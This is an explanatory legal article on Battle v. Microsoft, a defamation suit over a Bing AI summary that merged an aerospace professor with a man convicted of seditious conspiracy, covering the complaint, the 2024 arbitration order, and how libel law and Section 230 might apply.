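# Battle v. Microsoft: the defamation suit over a Bing summary that merged two men

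## The two men, the Bing summary and the complaint

*Battle v. Microsoft* is a defamation lawsuit about a short biography that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, generated with artificial intelligence. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace businessman and adjunct professor, filed the suit on July 7, 2023, in the federal district court for Maryland. According to the complaint, a search for his name produced a paragraph at the top of the results that described his own career and then a different man's prison sentence. That man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, had pleaded guilty in 2003 to conspiring to fight American forces in Afghanistan.

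Battle's central claim is libel, the form of defamation in which a false written statement of fact about a person is communicated to someone else and harms the person's reputation. He sued pro se, meaning without a lawyer. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI & Your Business* (2024) places the case among the first American suits over AI and libel. The court did not rule on whether the paragraph was libelous, because in October 2024 it sent the dispute to arbitration, a private procedure in which an arbitrator makes a binding decision instead of a judge or jury.

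### The two men

*Libel by Chatbot* (Browning, 2026), a law review article by a retired Texas appeals judge, gives the fullest published account of the complaint. The plaintiff, Jeffery Battle, lives in Laurel, Maryland, and was honorably discharged from the US Air Force. He runs a company called Battle Enterprises, teaches as an adjunct at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, and holds two bachelor's degrees and an MBA in aviation. His online name, "The Aerospace Professor", is also the title of the autobiography he was promoting in spring 2023.

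Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group from Portland, Oregon, some of whose members tried to reach Afghanistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001. On October 16, 2003, he and a co-defendant, Patrice Lumumba Ford, pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy, one of the 15 counts in their indictment. They admitted that they had intended to fight alongside al-Qaeda and the Taliban. In October 2001, they had flown to Hong Kong with others and crossed China to Kashgar, where they tried for several days to enter Pakistan but failed, according to the Department of Justice's *Jeffrey Battle and Patrice Lumumba Ford Plead Guilty to Seditious Conspiracy* (2003). On November 24, 2003, a federal judge sentenced each of them to 18 years in prison, according to the department's *Jeffrey Battle, Patrice Lumumba Ford Sentenced to 18 Years in Prison* (2003).

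The plaintiff's first name, Jeffery, differs from the convicted man's, Jeffrey, only in the order of two letters. A middle name would help distinguish them, but documents do not always include one. The attorney general's remarks on the day of the plea, published by the Department of Justice, use the full name "Jeffrey Leon Battle", while the department's two press releases use only "Jeffrey Battle". People also mix up the spellings. Another law firm's notice about the lawsuit, Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023), misspells the plaintiff's name as "Jeffrey".

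### The merged summary, sentence by sentence

The Bing paragraph, as Browning reproduces it from the complaint, has four sentences. The first introduces Jeffery Battle as The Aerospace Professor and as the head of Battle Enterprises and its subsidiary. The second covers his Air Force service, his post at Embry-Riddle and his degrees. Both sentences are true of the plaintiff.

The summary then reads, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", and adds that he had admitted two crimes, seditious conspiracy and making war on the United States. None of this is true of the plaintiff, though it is nearly true of Jeffrey Leon Battle. He did receive 18 years, but he pleaded guilty to a single charge, conspiracy to levy war, which is commonly called seditious conspiracy. The summary lists this one offense as two and makes it sound as if he had waged war, when his crime was planning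 to.

The last sentence of the Bing summary, about two years added to the prison term for refusing to testify before a grand jury, also refers to Jeffrey Leon Battle. The Justice Department's 2003 press releases mention only the 18-year term, but biographical accounts of him include the extra two years.

A reader cannot tell that the summary combines two men. The third sentence uses only their shared surname, which leaves out the one visible difference between them, the spelling of the first name. The fourth uses "he". The word "However" also implies a single subject, because the contrast between a respectable career and a serious crime makes sense only if both belong to the same person. Without "However", a suspicious reader might have guessed that two entries had run together. Browning also emphasizes the word, arguing that the transition expressly connected the two men as one.

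The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner calls this kind of error "libel by juxtaposition", which places true statements about different people together so that they seem to be about one person. Browning uses the same term and contrasts it with "libel by hallucination", where the statement is not true of anyone.

According to the complaint, as the firm quotes it, the paragraph also carried a notice and linked to Jeffrey Leon Battle's Wikipedia page. The notice began "This summary was generated using AI based on multiple online sources" and directed readers to "Learn more" links for the original sources. Only readers who followed the Wikipedia link would have found a man with a middle name and a differently spelled first name.

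### An independent search

There is evidence of the merged summary outside the complaint. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes about defamation by AI systems, ran the search around the time of the suit and got a version of the same text. Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations* reprints part of his report. Volokh's result also called the subject The Aerospace Professor and gave him the 18-year sentence, but it spelled the first name "Jeffrey", where the complaint has "Jeffery". Either Bing's output varied slightly between searches or one of the transcriptions contains an error.

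Volokh wrote that people got this result "at least sometimes". A commenter on the same Slashdot page reported running the search and not seeing the text as the lawsuit described it. The comment is weak evidence because it is anonymous and has no date or screenshot, but it is consistent with a summary that appeared only some of the time.

The search shows that Bing displayed the merged biography to at least one person other than Battle, but not how long the paragraph had been there or how regularly it appeared. Volokh also reported knowing of no other website that connected the two men. That makes it less likely that Bing had copied somebody else's mistake, though he could have missed such a site.

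### How a search engine can merge two people

An ordinary page of search results leaves the reader to work out who is who. In *Large Libel Models*, a Technology Policy Institute podcast interview, Volokh used the Battle case to compare such a page with an AI summary. Someone who searched without AI might see one story about a Jeffery and another about a Jeffrey, and might realize that they were different men. An AI summary interprets the results for the user, and it can be wrong even when each of the several steps behind it is reasonable.

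When a user searches for "Jeffery Battle", the search engine usually accepts close variants of the name too, because people often misspell names. The results can therefore include pages about a Jeffrey. In a list of links this is helpful, since a user who got the spelling wrong still finds the right person.

The software then gives passages from the top pages to a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, along with an instruction to summarize them. Cutting pages into passages can remove details that tell people apart. A biography tends to give the full name once, near the top, and then use "Battle" or "he", so a passage from further down may contain neither the first name nor the middle name. Other clues can mislead. Jeffery Battle was in the Air Force and Jeffrey Leon Battle was in the Army Reserve, so a mention of military service would not by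 itself show which man a passage was about.

At this point a careful system would sort the passages by person, a task called name disambiguation, by comparing employers, places, dates and middle names. It should separate the passages about a man who teaches at an aviation university from those about a man who went to prison in Oregon in 2003. It could then summarize one of them or state that two men have similar names. If the sorting fails, or if nobody has built it in, the model is asked for one summary of passages that all seem to be about someone called Battle. It will then most likely write a single biography, because in ordinary prose a paragraph that opens with a man's name and continues with "he" is almost always about one man.

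The model also adds the words that connect the facts. One person is unlikely to have both an adjunct post and a conviction for seditious conspiracy, and "however" is the usual English word for joining facts that seem at odds. Each half of a paragraph can therefore stay close to a real source even though no source connects the two.

The summary appears to combine two documents. Everand's *Jeffery Battle*, an author page on an e-book service, opens in almost the same words as the summary, giving the nickname, the company and the subsidiary in the same order. Both then cover the Air Force discharge and the Embry-Riddle appointment, though Bing's version omits the page's claim that the university is the Harvard of aviation. BookLife, a site for independent authors, carries the same biography. The second half of the summary presumably came from the Wikipedia page it linked to. Three years later,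 in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), Volokh described the case as the merging of two unrelated documents about people with similar names, and distinguished it from suits over claims that were invented outright.

Still, no public finding shows what went wrong inside Bing. Nobody outside Microsoft has shown which pages Bing retrieved for this search, and the similarity to the author biography does not prove that Bing used either site, because the same text was available in more than one place. The confusion may have begun before the language model wrote the summary. If Bing kept a database with one entry per person, and both men's pages were already under a single entry, the model would have accurately summarized the material it received.

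### Battle's complaints to Microsoft

Battle's dealings with Microsoft before the lawsuit are known from his complaint, as Browning recounts it. Battle discovered the problem while promoting his autobiography, which he had finished by May 2023. He reported it through Bing's online form, received a case number, and exchanged emails with the Bing team. He asked Microsoft to remove the information about Jeffrey Leon Battle and tried to give the company correct information about himself.

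According to the complaint, this removed the damaging results from Bing more than once, but they came back each time, under different web addresses or in other places connected with the autobiography. Microsoft may have been removing individual results, which would explain the pattern. Blocking one address doesn't change the underlying pages, and a system that can still retrieve pages about both men can combine them again. But the complaint does not show what Microsoft's staff did each time, so this is only one possible explanation.

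Battle alleged that by early June Microsoft had sent him only generic acknowledgments, and that the connection to the other man was still appearing. On June 23 an attorney sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist letter on his behalf, with a deadline of July 3. Four days after the deadline, Battle filed suit without an attorney. If his account is accurate, Microsoft had weeks of warning before the case began, which is relevant to fault in libel law.

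### The claims, the harm and the money

The lawsuit changed shape after Battle filed it. Browning describes two claims in the original complaint, libel and negligence, the latter meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Battle then filed four supplements, on July 26, August 14, August 21 and November 27, 2023. By the time the judge wrote an opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), there were seven counts:

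1. assault
2. libel and defamation
3. negligence
4. gross negligence
5. intentional disregard
6. strict product liability
7. product liability

The court cites the original complaint and the supplement of August 21 for this list, so the five extra counts probably arrived with the supplement. Some suit the facts much better than others. Assault in American civil law ordinarily means making someone fear immediate physical contact, which is hard to show from a paragraph on a search page. Under strict product liability, Bing would be treated as a defective product and Battle would not need to prove carelessness. "Intentional disregard" is not a standard claim in this area of law. The judge acknowledged the duty to read filings by people without lawyers generously, but did not assess any of the seven counts on its merits.

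The suit went from two plaintiffs to one, even as counts were added. According to Akin Gump's notice, Battle and his company, Battle Enterprises, LLC, filed the complaint together. The caption of the 2024 opinion names only Battle, and the opinion's account of the proceedings does not mention the company leaving the case. One likely reason for its departure is that a company, unlike an individual, cannot appear in federal court without a lawyer, and Battle did not have one.

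Battle asked for $25 million in actual damages, which compensate for real losses, as well as punitive damages, attorneys' fees and an order against Microsoft. The research project Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* quotes the request that the false information disappear from Bing's results "in perpetuity". That is a demanding remedy because Bing composes its summaries afresh, so Microsoft would have to delete the paragraph Battle had complained about and also prevent any future summary from merging the two biographies. He asked again on May 2, 2024, in a separate motion for an injunction.

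He alleged harm to his business, reputation and safety. He said that Microsoft had made him look untrustworthy and incompetent, and that he had stopped marketing and sales activity for his book and company. He also said that being labeled a terrorist put him at risk of wrongful detention and had endangered his family, and that he now needed to move.

These allegations are serious, but they mostly concern what Battle feared and how he responded. Halting the marketing was his own decision, though an understandable one. Browning describes no customer who cancelled an order after reading the summary, no university that withdrew a teaching offer, and no official who stopped Battle at an airport. Such incidents may have happened, but none appear in the published accounts of the case.

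There is also no public figure for how many people saw the paragraph. Microsoft's search records might contain one, along with the dates when the summary appeared and disappeared. Volokh's search is the only well-documented case of an outsider seeing the summary. It reveals little about damage, since Volokh took the result as a mistake and publicly explained that The Aerospace Professor had not pleaded guilty to anything. A stranger deciding whether to buy Battle's book or hire his company might have believed the same four sentences, but no such reader has come forward.

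## The order sending the case to arbitration

On June 10, 2024, eleven months after Battle filed his complaint, Microsoft asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration and to pause or dismiss the lawsuit. The company relied on the Microsoft Services Agreement, which people accept when they open a Microsoft consumer account. The agreement covers services including Bing and Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby granted the request on October 23, 2024, without a hearing. Her opinion is almost entirely about two questions of contract law, whether Battle had agreed to arbitrate disputes with Microsoft and whether that agreement covered his claims.

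### The standard and the two questions

Griggsby treated Microsoft's request as a motion for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide an issue without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. Under the standard the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland applies, the judge draws reasonable inferences in favor of the party opposing the motion, here Battle. But the judge can rely only on facts supported by the record, and an assertion in a complaint is not evidence.

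This rule hurt Battle. Microsoft supplied copies of its terms and a sworn declaration from Suzanne Fogerty, a senior product manager. Battle responded within a day, but Griggsby found that he had not addressed the substance of Microsoft's arguments. In the opinion, Griggsby repeatedly called the company's evidence "unrebutted".

The Federal Arbitration Act, which makes arbitration agreements as enforceable as other contracts, required Griggsby to decide whether Battle and Microsoft had a valid agreement to arbitrate and, if so, whether it covered this dispute. Ordinary state contract law, here Maryland's, largely governs whether an agreement exists. Federal law governs the agreement's scope, and a court must resolve doubts about that scope in favor of arbitration. If a valid agreement covers the dispute, the judge must send the case to arbitration.

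### The evidence that Battle agreed

Battle opened his Microsoft account in December 2003 and kept it active. According to Fogerty, Battle had to accept the terms then in force to create it. Microsoft updates its terms every 12 to 18 months, and the two versions relevant to the lawsuit date from August 2022 and September 2023.

Microsoft told the court that it announces updates by email and through "interrupt notices", windows that block the screen until the user clicks a button labeled "Next". Microsoft's records showed that Battle had clicked it on October 12, 2023. Griggsby concluded that Battle had accepted the original terms and both updates.

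The click is awkward for Microsoft because it came more than three months after Battle sued. Someone who clicks "Next" to get into an email account is unlikely to realize that this could take a pending lawsuit out of court. If the August 2022 terms bound Battle, Microsoft did not need the later click. Those terms were in force when he complained to Microsoft about the summary and when he sued, and Griggsby found no material difference between their arbitration clause and the 2023 one.

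The opinion gives no date for a click accepting the 2022 terms. Griggsby inferred that Battle had accepted them because he kept using the account, and Microsoft said nobody could do so without acknowledging each update. The inference is reasonable, and Battle offered no evidence against it, though a lawyer might have asked Microsoft for the record of the click.

Battle opened his account in 2003, but that probably proves little about arbitration. The opinion does not quote the terms from that year, and Microsoft's consumer contracts seem to have gained arbitration clauses much later. Ubergizmo (2011) reported on one in the terms for Xbox, the company's gaming service. Reports date the clause in the services agreement to 2012. Microsoft also put one in its license for Windows 8, which went on sale that year. The services agreement certainly had a clause by June 2014, when the advocacy group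 Alliance for Justice criticized it, according to eWeek's *Microsoft's New User Agreement Sparks Binding Arbitration Flap* (2014). Battle's agreement to arbitrate therefore depends on the updates he accepted after opening the account.

Maryland law also requires consideration, meaning that each side must give something in exchange for the other's promise. Griggsby found this in the parties' mutual promise to arbitrate. The opinion cites *Cheek v. United Healthcare* (2003), in which Maryland's highest court refused to enforce an employer's arbitration policy because the employer could change or cancel it at will, and so had not really promised anything.

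Microsoft also rewrites its terms regularly, but it gives account holders 30 days to reject a change to the arbitration section by mailing a signed notice. That limit on Microsoft's power makes its promise harder to dismiss as empty. A person who rejects a change must still arbitrate under the earlier version of the clause. The opinion does not mention a rejection notice from Battle or any argument from him about consideration.

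### What the clause covers

Under the arbitration clause, the parties are to spend 60 days trying to settle a dispute informally after one of them sends a formal notice. If they fail, they must use individual arbitration before the American Arbitration Association, a private organization that administers such cases. The arbitrator's decision is final except for limited court review.

The clause defines the term "dispute" to be "as broad as it can be". The definition includes "any claim or controversy" concerning Microsoft's services, under any legal theory, and lists tort, which includes libel and negligence. It excludes disputes over the validity or enforcement of intellectual property rights. Griggsby read these words literally and found that they covered all of Battle's claims.

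The arbitrator can award the same damages as a court, but can grant an injunction only to satisfy the individual's own claim, and not "relief that would affect non-parties". Battle wanted permanent removal, which would change what every Bing user sees, so Microsoft could argue that it affects non-parties. Battle could answer that his individual claim requires correcting a statement about him, and that other users have no stake in reading a false biography. Griggsby held that the arbitrator could award injunctive relief, but did not decide whether that could include the removal Battle wanted.

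### Battle's objections

Battle accused Microsoft of misleading the court by introducing new arbitration agreements after he sued. Griggsby replied that Battle had no evidence of fraud. That addresses the accusation of dishonesty but not the objection about timing. The matching clause in the 2022 terms is a better answer to that objection.

Battle also argued that the clause did not cover his assault claim, one of seven counts. Griggsby disagreed because the complaint based that claim, like the others, on Bing and Copilot, and the clause applies regardless of the legal theory.

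Finally, Battle argued that Microsoft had waived its right to arbitrate by changing its position while he was trying to resolve the problem informally. A company waives that right if it knows of it and acts inconsistently with it. Griggsby found that the communications Battle described did not meet this test. A company can discuss a complaint with a customer and still arbitrate later, and the clause itself calls for informal talks first.

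Battle could have made a different waiver argument, based on Microsoft's conduct during the lawsuit. A company can lose the right to arbitrate by first fighting the case in court, and Microsoft waited eleven months to file its motion to compel arbitration. But the opinion lists no earlier filing by Microsoft, so it does not show that the company used the court in a way that conflicted with arbitration.

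### Why the case was paused

Griggsby stayed the lawsuit, so it remains open but inactive during the arbitration. The opinion cites *Smith v. Spizzirri*, a May 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court held that a court must stay a case rather than dismiss it when the dispute belongs in arbitration and a party asks for a stay.

After a stay, either side can return to the same court to have an arbitrator's award confirmed or to challenge it. Battle could have appealed a dismissal right away, but a stay, which pauses the case for arbitration, ordinarily cannot be appealed until the case ends.

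Judge Griggsby denied Battle's separate motion for an injunction as moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide on it. The only reason the judge gave was that Battle's claims now belonged in arbitration. The judge did not rule on whether Bing had stopped merging the two men or whether Battle needed protection. Under a 1985 appeals court decision, *Merrill Lynch v. Bradley*, federal courts in Maryland can sometimes grant a temporary injunction to keep arbitration from becoming pointless, but Griggsby did not discuss that possibility.

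### Did the claims arise from Battle's use of Bing?

Griggsby wrote that Battle's claims "arise from his use of Microsoft services". That description is doubtful for a libel claim, which depends on what other people read. Battle discovered the problem by searching for his own name, but what he saw could not by itself have damaged his reputation. The alleged harm came from other people's searches and would have been the same if he had never opened a Microsoft account.

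The result does not depend on that description, though. The clause covers any claim "concerning the Services", whether or not it arises from the account holder's own use of a service, and a lawsuit about a paragraph that Bing generated plainly concerns Bing. On a literal reading, Griggsby reached the right result but had a stronger reason available.

It is harder to say whether courts should read such clauses literally. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, divided over that question in *Mey v. DIRECTV, LLC* (2020), a robocall case. Judge Rushing wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Harris wrote the dissent. Diana Mey had signed a cellphone contract with AT&T Mobility in 2012, agreeing to arbitrate "all disputes and claims between us". The contract defined "us" to include the company's affiliates. In 2015, AT&T's parent company bought DIRECTV, a satellite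 television provider. Mey later sued DIRECTV over automated sales calls, and DIRECTV invoked the cellphone contract.

The trial judge had refused to order arbitration because the clause could be read as limited to cellphone service. The majority held that the judge had reversed the test. A court must ask whether the clause can be read to include the dispute, and must order arbitration if it can. Earlier cases had required a "significant relationship" between the dispute and the contract, but the majority confined that requirement to clauses about disputes arising from or relating to the contract, and AT&T's clause was broader. The majority admitted that such wording could lead to "troubling hypothetical scenarios" but declined to decide the case on hypotheticals.

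*Mey* strongly supports the order against Battle, although Griggsby did not cite it. Microsoft's clause is also easier to defend than AT&T's because it requires some connection to Microsoft's services. If a Microsoft employee hit Battle with a car, his claim would concern the accident and not Bing, but a promise to arbitrate "all disputes" might still cover it.

In dissent, Harris argued that a court should ask what a reasonable customer would have understood when signing. In her view, someone buying cellphone service would not expect to lose the right to sue any company that AT&T's parent might later acquire. She said the majority's reading could require a customer to notify AT&T before bringing an employment discrimination claim against HBO, another company in the same corporate group. Her dissent helps Battle only by analogy, since he sued the company whose terms he had accepted. Still,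 a person who opens an email account may not expect to give up a jury trial over false statements the company makes to strangers years later.

Other courts have been less willing to enforce what lawyers call "infinite" arbitration clauses. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, refused to let DIRECTV use the AT&T clause on nearly identical facts, according to Woods Rogers' *To Infinity and Beyond Immediate Parties*. Mey won again in February 2021, after her case returned to the trial court, when the judge held the clause overbroad and unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, according to Global Arbitration News' *District Court Rules an Agreement Purporting to Require Arbitration of Any Dispute*. DIRECTV appealed that decision too, arguing that the agreement benefits consumers and that customers know what they are signing, according to Cole (2021), in *DirecTV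 Arbitration Clause 'Pro-Consumer,' 4th Circ. Told*.

The Federal Arbitration Act provides another argument for limiting these clauses. Its central section protects agreements to arbitrate a controversy "arising out of such contract or transaction". Battle's libel claim arises from what Bing showed its users, and he did not need the services agreement to prove any part of it. If courts read the phrase strictly, the Act might not require them to enforce a clause against a claim like his, even if the clause covers it.

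The opinion does not mention any argument by Battle based on unconscionability or on this phrase. The order was probably correct under Fourth Circuit precedent, given the arguments he made, but it is weaker authority against a future plaintiff who raises either argument.

### Who is bound

Arbitration depends on agreement, so someone who never accepted Microsoft's terms generally keeps the right to sue in court. A person who didn't sign a contract can lose that right, for example by trying to enforce the contract, but a libel plaintiff usually doesn't rely on the contract. If Bing published the same false summary about two people, the one who had opened a consumer account might get a private hearing while the other got a jury trial.

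It also matters whose agreement the defendant relies on. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia lawsuit that did reach a ruling on libel, OpenAI pointed to terms a journalist had accepted before asking its chatbot a question, as Browning recounts. The plaintiff was the man named in the answer, not the journalist. A user's agreement to arbitrate would not ordinarily bind the person the user asked about.

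The type of account can also matter. According to Microsoft's *Your Services Agreement made clearer*, the consumer agreement does not cover products for organizations with volume licenses, such as Microsoft 365 for businesses and schools, so a person with only a work account might never have accepted it. The original complaint, which Battle and his company filed together, raised the related question of whether an owner's personal account binds the business. Griggsby did not address it.

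Under Microsoft's current terms, which took effect on September 30, 2026, anyone who uses the services from that date agrees to the terms, not only account holders with a recorded click. Microsoft advises people who object to stop using the services and close their accounts. If the terms are taken literally, a person could accept the arbitration clause by searching Bing for evidence of being defamed. The *Battle* order does not establish that such a search is enough. Griggsby relied on the existence of an account and on notices that required a click, and courts are generally more reluctant to find agreement where a person merely visited a website without clear notice of its terms.

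The 2026 version also replaces the American Arbitration Association with JAMS, another private dispute resolution company, for cases begun after it took effect, according to a summary of changes from Microsoft (2026). The update adds mediation, at Microsoft's expense, for related cases that remain after each batch is resolved. The terms still allow claims in small claims court, as they did in the previous version (Microsoft, 2025). Small claims courts handle only modest sums, so the exception would have been little use to someone seeking $25 million.

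### What is known since the order

Accounts of the case published through July 2026 report no arbitration award, settlement, appeal or dismissal, and they do not establish that an arbitration began. After a court compels arbitration, someone must still file a demand with the organization that runs the process. If Battle had not filed a demand by September 30, 2026, Microsoft's current instructions would send him to JAMS, although the order describes an agreement to use the American Arbitration Association.

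The lack of news is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because arbitration is usually private and the parties could have settled without announcing it. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner wrote that "we may never know" how the case turned out.

*Emerging AI Legal Risks*, a July 2026 survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, states that the case will not produce an order to guide later AI defamation suits. Browning reached the same view in January. The stay leaves the lawsuit open, and an award could become public if either side asked the court to confirm it or set it aside. But a judge reviewing an award does not normally reconsider whether the arbitrator got the law right, so the court could confirm a decision for either side without ruling on whether the summary was libelous.

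## How libel law applies to the merged summary

No judge has applied libel law to Battle's claim, and there is no public sign that an arbitrator has. Much of the legal argument about the claim's strength starts from *Large Libel Models?* (2023), a law review article by Eugene Volokh, who also ran the Bing search. He tentatively concludes that AI companies can be liable under existing law for false statements their programs compose.

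### The elements in Maryland

Libel in Maryland requires that the defendant communicated a defamatory statement to someone other than the plaintiff, that the statement was false, that the defendant was legally at fault, and that the statement harmed the plaintiff. In *Anna Mantegna v. Marilyn J. Mosby, et al* (2023), an unreported opinion that does not bind other courts, Chief Judge Wells traced these requirements to *Offen v. Brenner*, a binding 2007 decision of the state's highest court.

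A statement is defamatory if it tends to expose a person to public scorn, hatred, contempt or ridicule, as an accusation of seditious conspiracy clearly does. Battle's own searches do not count as communication to a third person, but Volokh's search does. Volokh (2024) points out in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that a summary that reaches a single user is enough.

Battle never went to prison, so falsity also looks easy to prove, but Microsoft could argue that the statement about prison is true of the other man and that the summary only implied a connection to Battle. In *Mantegna*, the court declined to formally recognize defamation by implication. However, a footnote in the opinion supports such claims, quoting a 1992 decision of the state's highest court that treats a plain insinuation like a direct statement. Federal judges applying Maryland law allow these claims but demand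 "an especially rigorous showing" when the stated facts are literally true. The words must also suggest that the author intends or endorses the false meaning, which is hard to assess when no person wrote the text.

Battle has a good answer, which is that the summary made a direct statement, not just an implication. In a paragraph that had introduced only The Aerospace Professor, "Battle was sentenced to eighteen years" is a false statement about him. If a court did require some sign of endorsement, the word "However" would help to provide it.

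A private person suing for libel must prove at least negligence. The standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, more likely than not, as Maryland's highest court confirmed in *Seley-Radtke v. Hosmane* (2016). Battle's published evidence is thinnest on the element of harm.

### Juxtaposition before AI

Newspapers merged people's identities long before search engines did. On June 20, 1994, the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* reported on the first prosecution by the special counsel in the Whitewater investigation, which was connected to President Clinton's past business dealings. One defendant was Eugene Fitzhugh, a Little Rock lawyer accused of conspiring to defraud a federal agency of $900,000. The newspaper printed a photograph of J. Michael Fitzhugh, a former federal prosecutor, beside the story with the caption "Fitzhugh". It ran a correction the next day, but a jury still awarded the former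 prosecutor $50,000, and the Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld the award in *Little Rock Newspapers, Inc. v. Fitzhugh* (1997).

The newspaper argued that the article, read as a whole, was plainly about Eugene. The court disagreed, because the caption gave only a surname, the text used the bare surname seven times, and several of Michael Fitzhugh's friends had believed the story was about him, one of them for months. Arkansas had no precedent on wrong photographs, so the court relied on cases from other states. The closest to Bing's error is a 1905 Missouri case in which a newspaper put a man's picture in an article about a strikebreaker with the same name.

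Battle's case is stronger than Fitzhugh's on the question of meaning. A careful reader of the *Democrat-Gazette* could find the name "Eugene" in the article, while the text of the Bing summary contained no such clue.

*Fitzhugh* also helps Battle if Microsoft argues that he is a public figure. As a public figure, he would have to prove actual malice, meaning that Microsoft knew the summary was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Microsoft could point to his online brand and the autobiography he was promoting. But the Arkansas court treated Fitzhugh as a private individual, despite his years as a prominent prosecutor, because he had played no part in the Whitewater controversy. Battle likewise had no part in any controversy about terrorism. The US Supreme Court declined to review the Arkansas ruling, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *U.S. Supreme Court*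 (1998).

### The Section 230 dispute

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Whether Section 230 protects Microsoft therefore depends on who provided the information that The Aerospace Professor went to prison.

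Volokh's reasoning suggests that § 230 would not protect Microsoft. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* relies on a test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), under which a service loses its immunity if it "materially contribut[es]" to what makes the content unlawful. In Volokh's view, a program does this when it produces an accusation from texts that don't contain it, even if it borrows the words. Similarly, a blogger who copies each word from a different web page and arranges them into a new accusation is still its author.

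Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, made the strongest case for protection in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that language models use algorithms to rework third-party information, as search engines have long done, and that courts have repeatedly protected such reworking. One of her main precedents is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), which closely resembles Battle's case. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found a preview that ran together a reference to child indecency from another case and the title of his own, unrelated lawsuit, because a legal digest had listed the two cases one after the other. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected Google, even though Google had left the result up after he complained.

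*O'Kroley* is probably Microsoft's best precedent, since it protected a search engine that had created a false meaning by juxtaposition. But Google had excerpted a single page in its original order and marked the gap with an ellipsis, while Bing apparently drew on two pages and wrote connected sentences. Miers would call Bing's summary an augmented display of other people's information, whereas Volokh would say that Microsoft supplied new information by linking the two men. Volokh concedes that a program may still be immune if it accurately summarizes its sources in different words, so the two sides disagree mainly about summaries that add something. Volokh has the stronger argument on these facts because Bing's summary added the claim that made it defamatory.

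Miers has since moved toward Volokh's position. In a comment under her own article, she wrote that the "remixing" argument was not the strongest, and preferred to say that the user who types the query creates the content. That would not help Microsoft much, because a person who types "Jeffery Battle" contributes no accusation. By January 2026, in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, Miers was describing AI providers as at least partial creators of their output, outside Section 230, and calling for a new immunity designed for AI. Former Representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, also believes it does not cover content that ChatGPT creates. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* still defends the older view, comparing language models to protected online services because the models typically draw on, summarize or echo what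 others have written.

A Fourth Circuit precedent, which binds federal judges in Maryland, helps Battle more than any of these commentators' arguments. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), the court refused to give a background-check website immunity at an early stage of a lawsuit. The plaintiffs alleged that the site had condensed court records into its own misleading summaries of criminal charges. Miers herself listed the decision as a possible problem for AI companies. The case did not involve a language model, but it shows that a website can lose its immunity by rewriting accurate records badly.

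### Negligent design

If Section 230 does not apply, Battle still has to prove fault. One way is to challenge the system's design. Volokh borrows product liability law's test of whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For Bing, an alternative design might compare full names, dates and occupations before combining passages into one biography. Some of the information needed for that comparison was on the Wikipedia page that the summary linked to.

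Battle would probably need an expert to show that such a check was practical in 2023. Microsoft's expert could reply that the check would have slowed searches, or split one person's biography into two whenever a page left out a middle initial. Fitzhugh had an easier task, because jurors do not need an expert to know that a newspaper should check whose photograph it is printing. At least under the Georgia judge's reasoning in *Walters v. OpenAI*, it would also not be enough for Battle to show that Microsoft knew its software sometimes made mistakes.

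### Does a complaint give a company knowledge?

Battle could also rely on his complaints. Probably nobody at Microsoft knew, when designing Bing's summaries, that they would confuse these two men, but a complaint can make the company aware of the error. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh proposes "notice and blocking", under which a company that learns of a specific falsehood should add the claim to a list and filter it out of future answers. A company that knows of the falsehood and fails to act fairly promptly would then be publishing it with actual malice.

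Proof that Microsoft received Battle's emails would not prove that it knew what they said. In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 case that created the actual malice rule, the newspaper's files contained stories that contradicted an advertisement it had printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove knowledge, because the people responsible for the publication had to have that knowledge themselves. If Battle's emails drew only automatic replies, Microsoft could argue that no responsible employee had read them.

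That defense has limits. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court found actual malice where a newspaper had deliberately avoided the truth, in part by not listening to tapes that might have cleared the man it accused. Volokh would not make AI companies investigate every genuine dispute over facts, but Battle's complaint was easy to check. An employee who read it and opened the Wikipedia link would have seen that there were two men. So an emailed complaint can give a company knowledge of an error if it reaches someone responsible for the output and contains enough information to show the error. A company that leaves such emails unread may be negligent, or reckless if it does so on purpose. The later letter from Battle's attorney is harder to dismiss as just one of many complaints.

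The alleged removals may be better evidence than the emails. If results disappeared after Battle complained, someone at Microsoft probably looked at them, although companies sometimes remove material as a precaution without deciding whether it is false.

If the false statements returned after Microsoft removed them, that would show that the fix had failed and, after the first time, that Microsoft could expect it to fail again. It would not show that anyone at Microsoft knew the text was back. Volokh accepts that filters will miss some reworded versions, and says that reasonable steps should be enough to avoid liability for knowing falsehood. Blocking any summary that connected The Aerospace Professor to the conviction would look like reasonable care, even if a variant slipped through. Continuing to delete single web addresses after several reports that this did not work would start to look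 reckless. Battle's account fits the second case better, but confirming it would require Microsoft's internal records.

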